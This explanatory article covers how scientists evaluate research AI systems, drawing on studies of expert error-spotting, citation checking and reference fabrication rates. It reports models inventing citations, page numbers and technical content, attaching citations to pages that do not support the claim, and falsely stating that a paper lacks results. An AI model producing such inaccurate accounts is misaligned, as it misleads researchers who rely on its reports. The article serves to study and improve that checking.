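# How Scientists Evaluate Research AI Systems and Check Their Claims Against the Literature

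## What does it mean for a scientist to evaluate a research AI?

A research AI system is software that does part of the work of science, such as answering questions from published papers, analysing data, proposing hypotheses, writing papers or proving theorems. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that this training doesn't require the model's claims to be true, or even to occur in its source material. The output can therefore read like competent science and still be wrong. Domain scientists, who judge AI output in their own field of research, are best placed to notice these errors. They rely partly on what they already know and partly on cross-reference checking, which means comparing a claim with the source it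 cites and with other published work.

Machines took part in research before language models did. Adam, a laboratory robot that King and others built to study yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability of each. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of systems that automate research, notes that robots of this line logged their hypotheses and the origin of each in machine-readable form, so an outsider could audit every claim. Today's agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own next action, can search, remember and criticise their own drafts, but none of these abilities amounts to an independent check.

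### What the scientist has to judge

The most familiar systems answer questions about the literature. They are usually retrieval-augmented, meaning that software fetches passages from a collection of papers and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer, normally with citations. OpenScholar, a well-known example, also reorders the passages by relevance and checks its own draft. The scientist receives a paragraph or a long report. Each sentence may be right or wrong independently of the others, and each citation is a claim about another document. For long reports, evaluators sometimes do a statement-level audit, in which they split the text into single statements and check a sample one by one.

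The output of idea generators is harder to check against the literature. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gave four systems the titles and abstracts of the same five papers and had them write research proposals. ResearchAgent wrote the problem, the method and the experiment in separate stages. Agent Laboratory staged a dialogue between models in the roles of postdoc and PhD student, while Co-Scientist ranked competing hypotheses in a tournament and reworked them. Each proposal describes work that nobody has done, so scientists can't yet test whether the idea is correct. Ding and colleagues observe that evaluators instead have a person or another model rate how novel and plausible the idea seems, as a proxy.

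Data-analysis agents write and run code, and the scientist receives the code, a number and often a plot. In principle anyone can check the result by rerunning the code, but the materials needed to do so are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems of all kinds and found that 20 came with published code but only 9 with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Even when a result can be reproduced, the analysis may have addressed the wrong question.

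End-to-end systems chain these steps and deliver a manuscript. People usually still choose the field and decide which manuscripts anyone sees. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an attempt to loosen both constraints. People set only a broad area, the AI chose the question, and nobody filtered the output. All five runs completed the question, experiments, writing, an AI review and a revision, and the local computing ran on a laptop. Filtering matters when judging such a paper because the best of fifty manuscripts is much weaker evidence about a system than the only one it wrote.

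If a theorem prover writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Experts have to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For some fixed δ greater than zero, the model constructed sets with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many *n*. Erdős had conjectured that no such δ exists. King recounts that an outside group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the proof.

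A single output often mixes claims that need different checks. For example, an agent may fit an equation that predicts new data well and then claim that the equation is the true physical law. Comparing the predictions with new data checks how well the equation fits, but not whether it is the true law. Ding and colleagues warn that the soundest part of an output tends to make an unchecked interpretation beside it seem more credible.

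### Scores, ratings and expert judgement

The most common way to measure an AI system is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that the evaluation treats as correct. A program compares the system's answers with the reference answers and reports the percentage correct. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and it works as long as someone can write down the right answers beforehand. A lay user's rating needs no reference answer, but it records whether a reply was clear and seemed useful, and a well-written wrong answer can score high on both.

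*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a specialist adds to an evaluation. The researchers asked a retrieval-augmented system how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer was accurate but incomplete, and a model developer noted only that it lacked important detail. A domain expert saw that it had left out the main trial, which produced most of the lessons about improving the array, and recorded an error of chronology as well as an omission. The paper cites a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, in which only 28 percent of the studies used domain experts.

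Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has tried to combine low-effort measurement with expert judgement in a scheme called EAIRA (Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants). *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's four types of test as of February 2025.

Multiple-choice questions measure breadth of knowledge. In astronomy, a language model generated 4,425 of them from 885 review articles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 85.0 percent correctly. Open-response tests require free text or working code. SciCode, one such test, has 80 programming problems from real research, and the leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only 7.7 percent of the complete problems. The gap between these scores is a reason not to infer research ability from recall.

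When a program cannot grade the outputs, people grade them with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for scoring each output. Seven PhD-level experts graded GPT-4o's answers about atomic layer deposition, a technique for growing thin films, on quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy. The average quality score was 3.7 out of 5, but 36 percent of the questions received at least one below-average score. Careful studies also use blind grading, in which the graders do not know which system or person produced an answer. They report inter-rater agreement, or how often graders agree, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

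In EAIRA's lab-style experiments, a specialist brings a research problem, gives several models the same prompts, and grades each reply from A, the standard of a human researcher, down to F. One problem, in August 2024, was how to save the state of a language model during training without slowing the training down. A prize-winning conference paper had solved it a few months earlier. Claude 3 and the largest Llama 3 model got an F for literature search because they made things up. Perplexity Pro, which retrieves documents before it answers, got mostly As, but it had found the paper, so its grades are better evidence of search than of reasoning.

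In field-style experiments, evaluators observe many scientists doing their own work. On 1 November 2024, Argonne recorded 180 conversations between its researchers and OpenAI's o1-preview, then surveyed the researchers. Of those surveyed, 59 percent reported a noticeable or significant gain in productivity and 50 percent called the solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21 percent saw anything notably novel. These are volunteers' impressions, and they did not show which of the model's scientific skills were weak. Cappello and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of a model or a person) to score 125 of the conversations on 29 criteria, though they say a human still needs to validate those scores. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests, so the scheme's design is of more lasting interest than its figures.

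Such designs reflect two different reasons for asking a machine a question. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021), name them after two English universities. In the Cranfield paradigm, which goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's comparisons of library card indexes at Cranfield, the person asking wants information and knows less than the system, and a good system meets that need. In the Manchester paradigm, named partly for Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence there, the examiner already knows the answer and asks to test what the system can do. The distinction is not always clear. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) gives the example of a question that a college applicant might sincerely ask, about which programme at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, but that also appears in a reading-comprehension test.

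Domain scientists play both roles, and the role affects what they can judge. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists question a system about their own papers. This is a pure example of the Manchester arrangement, and the scientists could catch errors because they knew what the answers should be. If the same scientists used the system to learn about a neighbouring field, they would be Cranfield askers. They could report whether a reply helped them, but often could not tell whether it was true.

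### Four questions about one claim

To cross-reference a claim, a scientist checks whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the rest of the literature agrees, and whether anyone has published the result before. A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a research AI writes that cerium oxide in the electrolyte doubles the life of a zinc-ion battery, and cites a 2021 paper (this example and its papers are invented). It then claims, as a new explanation, that the oxide binds free water.

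A chemist starts by looking up the reference in a bibliographic database. In the example, the paper exists, the details match, and the journal has not retracted it. If the search had found nothing, or if the title and identifier had belonged to different papers, this would be a fabricated citation, which is a reference that does not exist or whose authors, title, journal or identifier are partly invented.

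Next, the chemist opens the paper to check source support, which means that the cited source contains what the claim attributes to it, at the same strength. The cells did last twice as long at a slow charging rate, but the additive made no difference at a fast rate. The AI left out the charging rate, so the paper supports a narrower claim than the one the AI wrote. This check doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since the paper may be mistaken, or the claim may be true even though the paper doesn't back it.

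The chemist checks the claim against the literature and finds four more papers that report the doubling. Three reanalyse the 2021 measurements and the fourth is a review that repeats them. A separate laboratory tried the additive and saw no effect. King holds that the independence of evidence matters more than the number of citations. On that principle, the five papers that report the doubling count as one result for the claim, and the separate laboratory's finding counts as one against.

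The remaining claim to check is the explanation about water. A search for "cerium oxide" finds no earlier proposal of it, but a search for the older name "ceria" finds a 2012 thesis with the same mechanism, so the idea is not new. As King notes, a failed search does not establish that no earlier paper exists, because the work may be inaccessible, badly indexed or written in unexpected terms. Finding an earlier publication supports an AI's statement if the AI presented it as established fact, but refutes a claim that the idea is original.

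### When the published answers run out

All four comparisons need a reference answer, and a frontier claim has none because published work neither settles nor contradicts it. The chemist can still check that the papers behind the claim's premises exist and support them. A novelty search that finds no earlier version of the claim shows only that it is unfamiliar, and false claims are often unfamiliar too.

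An AI's answer is harder to check the closer the problem is to open research. Argonne chose its first three lab-style problems to cover this range: one had a solution more than two years old, one had a solution only a few months old, and one was open. A model may have seen the older solution in its training data, and it may find the recent one by searching, as Perplexity Pro did. Some evaluators go further with a shadow evaluation, in which an AI receives the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result, so only a few people know the answer beforehand. An open problem has no known answer for the model to remember or retrieve, or for the specialist to grade against. The specialist must work out whether the proposed solution holds, which can itself be a piece of research.

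The two paradigms also stop helping when a claim is at the frontier of research. A Manchester examiner knows the answer and a Cranfield asker hopes the system does, but possibly nobody knows whether a frontier claim is true. The verdict has to come from outside the conversation, through an experiment, a calculation or, in mathematics, a proof checker. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* avoids this problem by treating "questions with no public ground truth" as a type of failure in its procedure for choosing questions. This makes the output easier to check, but it excludes much of what scientists would most like to know.

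Until an outside test is available, evaluation depends heavily on specialists, because the most important errors are often plausible, such as a reversed sequence of experiments or two theories merged because they look alike. Specialists also miss errors, including citation errors, and they have little time. Cappello and colleagues estimate that a lab-style experiment takes roughly 4 to 12 hours per attempt. They had a language model write the questions for their climate benchmark because climate scientists were already overcommitted.

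## What do scientists look for in an AI answer, and what do they miss?

Much of what researchers know about how specialists read AI answers comes from a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center. In the study, scientists questioned a retrieval-augmented system about their own papers. The team wanted to learn which errors experts notice unaided and which they notice only when told where to look.

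The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from the winter of 2023–24. The team chose it because it could run on local machines and they could inspect each step, which let them tell a failed search from a failure of the model. For each question, software picked up to 60 sentences from the papers by similarity of meaning and passed them to the model with their paper titles and section headings. The model's instructions were to answer only from those sentences, cite its sources, and say when the material was insufficient. Some of the system's failures come from this design, which never gave the model the figures, and others from the model itself, which was far weaker than those of late 2026.

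In the first phase, two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on every answer. One works in aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, and the other in non-destructive evaluation, finding flaws in materials without damaging them. They and a model developer then labelled each line of the comments with the fault it described. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were shared, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. The developer tended to record failures to process the material, such as a missed table. The scientists thought more about the effect on a reader and often wrote "misleading". The team later dropped that label, since nearly any error can mislead, and merged the rest into an error schema, a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

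In the second phase, the team tested the schema with ten other scientists and engineers, recruited through internal networks at NASA Langley, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each expert chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three that spanned all of them. In a two-hour session, the experts first read the answers while thinking aloud and pointed out whatever seemed wrong, then judged the answers with a checklist based on the schema.

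### Seven kinds of error

All ten experts found incorrect answers without help. Six noted answers that were entirely wrong, and eight noted answers that were broadly right but wrong in detail. In one answer from the first phase, the system reported that a simulation differed from experiment by up to 16 percent, but the paper gave a range of 1 to 14 percent. In another case, the system explained a method fairly well but put the wrong symbols in the equation, so anyone who tried to use the equation would fail.

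Hallucinations are plausible statements that the model has made up. One expert asked about "BVI noise", meaning blade-vortex interaction noise, which helicopter rotors produce. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", although the letters don't match, and discussed the wrong type of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader who didn't know the abbreviation would have had little reason to doubt it. Another expert asked what a diffractive optic is. The system described an element that changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert pointed out that a diffractive optic works by diffraction, hence the name. The system also cited nonexistent parts of documents, such as page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

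Incomplete answers were as common as incorrect ones, and again all ten experts noticed some. One was the answer about the microphone array, which was accurate but left out the main trial. Another, about how engineers had measured the microphones' performance, correctly named four measurements, including sensitivity and background noise, but left out the test conditions. Sensitivity figures mean little without the frequency and sound pressure used in the test. An answer about the limits of a satellite-navigation model discussed computing demands but missed the paper's central point, that the number of satellite combinations grows exponentially.

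The schema separates omissions from incorrect statements because they need different remedies. A reader who checks each sentence of an answer against the paper will find a wrong number but not a missing section, because every sentence in the answer may be accurate. One expert worried that only someone who had read the paper closely would know that something was missing.

Some answers were sound but did not address the question. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made, got a description of their properties and uses, and commented, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Another asked for experimental results and got the design goals. Missing background knowledge also caused misunderstandings. One engineer asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", and the answer did not reflect that a system which acts only in a crash has no role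 in normal operation.

Synthesis errors appeared when a question covered several papers. Eight experts complained of disjointed answers, which typically summarised each paper separately without connecting them. In the first phase, the system also identified a theme common to "all three papers" when there were four, and then drew on the fourth. Formatting problems, mostly wordiness, were less serious but could hide the useful part of an answer. The last category, system failures, covers technical limits of the software. In one case, the system reported that a paper gave no specific numerical results, although a table on page 8 contained them.

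Martin-Boyle and colleagues also sorted all 188 questions from the two phases into 11 types and counted the errors in each. Questions about method, critical evaluation, practical application and wider context had the most errors, and the team concludes that such systems struggle most when they have to interpret research. But these were also among the most common types in the sample, so the totals alone do not show that they were harder. The mix of errors within a type is more informative. On questions about how a study was carried out, 44 percent of the recorded errors were omissions, apparently because the system failed to collect steps scattered across the paper.

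### Free reading and the checklist

All ten experts compared the answers with their papers. They checked numbers and equations, and some looked up whether a cited section contained the material. But when the system supplied a full reference, only one expert set out to check its details. The table shows how many experts noted some of the errors in each part of the session.

| Error | Experts noting it in free reading | Experts noting it with the checklist |
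|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Question misunderstood | 8 | 1 |
| Disjointed answer | 8 | 1 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong or invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten experts noted misreadings in free reading and none did with the checklist, so the last column seems to show mainly what the checklist added. It added little for most errors, because the experts had already seen them. The main exception was citation details. One expert noted errors in them unprompted, and eight did with the checklist, though only five of the eight are named in the study's text. In the study's example of an unprompted catch, an expert happened to see mistakes in their own name.

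These results are more striking because the system was supposed to answer from, and cite, papers that the experts themselves had written, so they knew enough to spot a wrong co-author or journal. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test. The sessions were short, and checking a reference means looking up the authors, year, journal and identifier one by one. Many of the experts may also not have known that language models invent such details, and only three of them regularly used these models for scholarly work. A further reason may be that an optics specialist notices a false claim about diffraction because it contradicts something they know well, but nobody remembers identifiers well enough to notice a wrong digit.

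The checklist included a question on whether a citation's author names, year, venue, title and identifier were all correct. This probably explains most of the increase, but the study doesn't prove it, because every expert used the checklist second and no comparison group read the answers twice without it. The study also has no independent count of the errors in these answers, so the share that experts missed in either part is unknown.

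The checklist did not replace free reading either, because experts can use their own knowledge to spot new kinds of error that a checklist based on past failures may not cover. The team had written the checklist from the errors of the first phase. In the second phase, the experts found three kinds of hallucination that it had no specific question for: invented mathematics, invented technical content, and false statements about the wider field. The diffractive-optics definition was one of these hallucinations.

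The experts found the checklist tiring. It has 34 questions according to the study, though the printed version has 31. Applying 34 questions to all twelve answers would require about 400 judgements. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose giving each expert a shorter list focused on the errors that expert tends to overlook, and having software do routine work such as looking up references.

The study sampled ten people in science and engineering at one institution, and each judged answers about papers they had written. Authors are unusually good at noticing when a main point is missing, so other readers would probably catch fewer omissions. The study may understate how often researchers check citations, because a researcher who plans to put a reference into a manuscript has more reason to check it than a volunteer in a test session. The error rates are specific to Mixtral 8x7B and should not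 be used as estimates for 2026 systems. The participants' reading habits depend more on the reader than on the model, so they may well persist with stronger systems, but the study did not test this.

### What the experts wanted from an answer

Many of the experts treated their questions as tests. One combined easy and hard parts in the same question to find where the system would fail. Another wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would simply agree. Several compared the answers with what they had seen from commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT.

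Scientists value admissions of ignorance. When the system acknowledged that it could not read a paper's figures and gave no estimate, one expert called this "a very virtuous response". Another would have preferred the model to say plainly that it had insufficient information, rather than supply the most probable words as it tends to. But an admission can also be false, and a reader who trusts modest answers would accept it. In the case of the table on page 8, the system said the paper did not contain results that were there. In the first phase, it had replied that the papers did not explicitly state a microphone array's architecture, although one paper's whole purpose was to explain it.

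The experts also wanted answers to be technically precise and to grasp the main point, but some answers did only one of these. One expert described answers that reworded the paper correctly but didn't answer the question. Several wanted the system to draw on more than the papers it was given. One said that useful analysis of a paper "must also have access to the world of papers". When others asked questions that required outside knowledge, the model tended to answer from its training, against its instructions, and the experts found these broad answers unsatisfying.

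The scientists disagreed about how much detail and uncertainty an answer should include. Some asked for full technical detail, while others found the same amount wordy and preferred a summary. Some welcomed an admission of uncertainty, but it frustrated others when they expected a definite answer. An average score would hide these differences, because an answer can get a middling average either when most readers find it mediocre or when half like it and half don't.

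Even an author with the paper at hand has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and experts sometimes changed their minds about whether an error was the system's or their own. One thought the wording of the question might have caused an unexpected answer. The research team had the same difficulty when it asked how a study's qualitative findings complemented or contradicted its quantitative ones. The team expected a point-by-point comparison, but the system explained how interviews had added context to the survey trends, which the team accepted as a reasonable reading.

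### Checking in everyday work

Researchers who use AI to find literature often know that it can fabricate citations. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who write with these tools: four computer scientists, two biologists, a political scientist and a doctoral student in English. One biologist uses language models daily but copies each title ChatGPT suggests into Google Scholar or an ordinary search engine. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," the biologist said. The political scientist complained of journals created "out of thin air" and said everyone knows about the problem.

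The contrast with the NASA experts makes sense because the two groups had different tasks. The interviewees ask for papers they have not read and may want to cite, so the obvious first check is whether a paper exists. The NASA experts knew their papers existed and concentrated on the content.

The interviewees described a cycle of checking that continues after the first search. They check that the suggested papers are relevant, then that the AI's summaries match the papers, and then that the AI's drafting or editing has preserved the meaning. Editing can undo earlier checks. Several interviewees had seen a rewrite move a citation from one phrase to another, so that a reference they had already verified was now attached to a claim it was never meant to support. Nogueira and colleagues also found that nobody had a lasting record of which outputs they had verified, how they had verified them,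 or whether the verified text survived later edits. One interviewee opened separate chats to stop old paragraphs from influencing new ones, which spread the evidence of their checking across several conversations.

Some tools make this easier by linking each statement to a passage in the source, and one of the biologists valued NotebookLM, a Google tool, for that reason. Usage logs suggest that people follow such links more as they gain experience, though still not often. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from February to August 2025 for Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. One part of Asta writes reports with in-text citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper and a link to the paper's page.

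The rate of clicks on these citations rose by 27 percent between a user's first and fourth question. Yet users followed a link to a paper in only about one report in twenty (5.5 percent of reports that a language model had rated high in quality and 3.8 percent of those it had rated low). Users who didn't click may still have checked the report. Some will have found the excerpt sufficient, known the paper already, or looked it up elsewhere, and Haddad and colleagues use these clicks as a sign of satisfaction. But the system selects the excerpt, so a reader who stops there won't see a limiting condition that appears elsewhere in the paper.

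Researchers most often check AI-written code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty surveyed researchers, most of them at US universities, in the summer of 2025 for *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Respondents described one recent task and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62 percent of them. Of 506 usable accounts, 53 percent mentioned running the code, 23 percent inspecting its output and 19 percent reading it. Only 9 percent mentioned consulting documentation, published work or another reference. About 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned review by a colleague. An earlier interview study of 14 scientists, which O'Brien and colleagues summarise, found similarly informal habits, including asking the tool to explain its own code.

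A program that runs without an error message can still compute the wrong quantity, just as a fluent paragraph can misreport a paper. A researcher who wants thicker lines on a plot can see whether the code worked, but someone who merges two datasets may not notice that the resulting table is missing rows. Some respondents had good methods for catching such errors. One ran the code on two small data files made so that the answer was easy to work out, and another ran it on a small dataset with a known regression result. Others admitted that they read less as a project grew longer and more complicated.

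Researchers who described more kinds of check were no more confident in their evaluation than those who described fewer, though these accounts may leave out checks that people made but didn't think to mention. Confidence rose instead with researchers' trust in the tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with their belief that they could have done the task alone (0.30). A scientist's assurance that they have verified some code is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly they checked it. Experience made little difference to the checks people described, but it did affect whom they trusted. Researchers with less than about four years of programming tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to do the opposite.

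People outside research also check selectively. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in the winter of 2024–25. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One participant relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important and complex matters, especially in unfamiliar areas. Of those who reported encountering a hallucination, 58 percent recognised it by the poor quality of the content. The survey could only count errors that people noticed, and a well-formed reference with the wrong authors does not look like poor content. Although 82 percent already knew that models make things up, a few participants lost trust during the survey after seeing an example.

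### Knowledge of the field and knowledge of the tool

*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on what researchers need to know to check AI output well. The review screened 194 articles from 2022 to 2025, selected 40, and grouped the skills they described into eight competencies. Subject knowledge combined with oversight of the AI's output came first, with 123 mentions. Judging when to use AI at all had 55 mentions, and ethics and academic integrity had 53. Documenting the use of AI so that others can reproduce it had 29, and technical knowledge of how AI systems work and fail had 16.

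The counts give only a rough ranking because Ribeiro and colleagues added the mentions extracted by people to those extracted by a language model without removing duplicates. Frequent mention also shows what the articles' authors consider important, but is not evidence that a skill helps people catch more errors.

The NASA study offers a little evidence of that kind, and it suggests that technical knowledge of AI should rank higher. Subject knowledge let one expert see that the diffractive-optics answer had the physics wrong. But nine of the ten experts, all judging answers about their own papers, did not set out to check author names and identifiers. Doing that requires also knowing that a language model can describe a paper accurately and still get its reference wrong. For most of the ten, one checklist question was enough to supply that knowledge.

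## How is a claim checked against the source it cites?

A scientist who distrusts an AI's references needs a way to check them without relying on noticing something odd. A thorough check has six steps, each of which catches errors that the others miss. The scientist splits the text into single claims, matches each claim to its citation, confirms that the cited source exists, finds the relevant passage, compares that passage with the claim, and checks whether the source has since been retracted or refuted.

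### The six steps

The scientist first splits the text into individual claims, because one sentence often contains several. "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice and protected their kidneys" contains two, and a source may support only one of them. Each claim has to keep the conditions of the original sentence, such as "in mice", because "the drug protects kidneys" is a much broader claim. Splitting can't reveal what the text left out, and people also disagree about which statements need a check. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which human annotators struggled to agree on what counted as a scientific claim worth checking.

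By matching claims to citations, a scientist can find the claims that have no citation, but learns nothing about the sources themselves. Matching is difficult when a paragraph has a single reference at the end, because the writer may have meant it for the last sentence or for all of them. A checker who applies the reference to every sentence may record failures for claims that the writer never attributed to that source.

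Confirming that a source exists means looking up the reference and its details, which most of the NASA experts did not do until a checklist prompted them. Looking up the reference catches fabricated citations, but a search by title alone misses some of them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with corrupted details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and conference but the wrong authors throughout. All the people named were prominent in the field, so a specialist might well have found the reference convincing. A real source with correct details may still have nothing to do with the claim.

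The scientist therefore opens the source and looks for the passage that bears on the claim. This catches citations to real papers that don't contain what the writer attributed to them. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) describe authors who claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The sources they cited did not mention the syndrome. Sometimes the passage is there but only repeats another paper's result. Many researchers count such a secondary quotation as an error, because the reader doesn't find the original evidence and the paper in between may have misreported it. Finding the passage doesn't catch these errors unless the scientist also follows the reference back to the original study.

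Knowledge of the field helps most in comparing the passage with the claim. The numbers, conditions and direction of the effect have to match, and so does the strength of the claim. A passage that reports two things occurring together doesn't support a claim that one causes the other. Some mismatches are small. In one of Baethge and Jergas's examples, an author cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The tone of an AI's answer doesn't indicate its accuracy. In six models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared, how confidently a model worded a paragraph didn't correlate with how well its claims held up.

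A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong if the source is wrong. In the last step, the scientist therefore looks for a retraction, a correction or later work that overturned the finding. This catches claims that accurately report a discredited paper, but it misses errors that nobody has discovered yet.

### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators summarise the checks on a whole text with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose an AI writes a report with ten claims. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

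If the AI deletes the two bad citations but keeps the claims, precision rises to 1.00, but recall stays at 0.60 because the report supports no more of its claims than before. Precision alone can therefore make a system that cites little look better than it is.

Both numbers also depend on what the evaluator accepts as support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, uses a language model to grade citations. The model is instructed to accept a snippet as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so a half-supported claim passes. For recall, the model decides whether each sentence needs a citation, and a sentence that needs one but has none scores zero.

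Abu Ahmad and colleagues define precision and recall differently. Their precision is the share of references whose title or identifier matches a real publication. Their recall is the number of matching references divided by five, the median number of references the models gave, and is capped at 1. A model that gives four references, three of them real, scores 0.75 for precision and 0.60 for recall. The ten-claim report had the same scores, but these are calculated without opening any source. They then combine the two numbers as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, which gives 0.67 here. The best of their 18 models, Perplexity's web-searching Sonar, averaged 0.45 on this combined score.

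### How often models invent references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, measured how often models invent references on request. They tested 13 models, each from a different company and released between December 2024 and September 2025, in 40 fields of computer science. Each request named a field and a representative paper, and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. The models produced 331,809 references that software could read. The software searched for each title in DBLP (a computer-science bibliography), Google Scholar and the open web, and accepted a reference if the closest title it found was more than 90 percent similar to the one cited. The team checked 800 of these verdicts by hand and found eight mistakes, all valid references that the software had marked as invalid.

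Overall, 50.3 percent of the references were invalid, and Xu and colleagues treat these as fabricated. The rate was 14.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, 21.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9 percent for GPT-5, 59.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. The average across all the models also varied by subject, from 28.8 percent in computational linguistics to 80.2 percent in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek, the best model overall, ranged from 2.6 percent in computer vision to 52.5 percent in its worst field.

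The models did best with famous papers, which kept appearing when the team repeated a request, and worst with recent ones. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6 percent were invalid, compared with 98.8 percent of those dated 2025, a year that most of the models' training data can barely have covered. A scientist with limited time should therefore check recent references on narrow subjects first.

The test was harsh because the instructions told the models to answer from their own knowledge and forbade an empty list. A model that could produce only six suitable papers but had to supply thirty could comply only by inventing the rest. Web search combined with step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5 did worse with them (59.0 percent of references invalid) than without them (42.5 percent). But Xu and colleagues warn that the outside service they used to switch on search may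 not have activated the companies' full search tools. Their figures are better evidence about models recalling references than about systems that retrieve papers before answering.

The team also tested the 13 models as citation checkers. Each model saw 100 references one at a time, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and had to decide whether the title, authors, year and venue together matched a real publication. The average accuracy was 38 percent, while random guessing would give about 50. GPT-5 judged 36 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 27. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than guessing, with 56 correct, and it did so by rejecting all 50 invalid references along with 44 of the 50 valid ones. The references came from published conference papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones, which were probably harder to spot than random inventions. The result doesn't apply to software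 built specifically to verify citations, but it is a good reason not to ask a chatbot whether its own references are real.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Systems that search the web usually link to pages that exist, so the later steps matter more for them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models as deep-research agents, which answer a research question by searching repeatedly and then writing a long report with citations. Software split each report into sentences, attached each citation to the uncited sentences before it, and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgements to calibrate the model. The table gives the results for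 six of the commercial models tested, all since replaced.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations nearly always linked to a relevant page, but more than half the time the page did not support the sentence citing it. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the linked page supports the statement, so a true statement fails if the page doesn't contain it.

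When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, cited pages supported the claims attached to them less often. The rate fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, because a model that has read many pages can more easily attach a fact to the wrong one. A long list of relevant references therefore doesn't show that they were carefully matched to the text.

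The exact percentages may not be reliable. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and some of the sentences it tested may have had a citation only because the software's matching rule assigned one. The study describes 130 questions, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. The questions covered many subjects and the sources were web pages, so success rates may be higher or lower for reports that cite scientific papers.

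### Fabricated references in published papers

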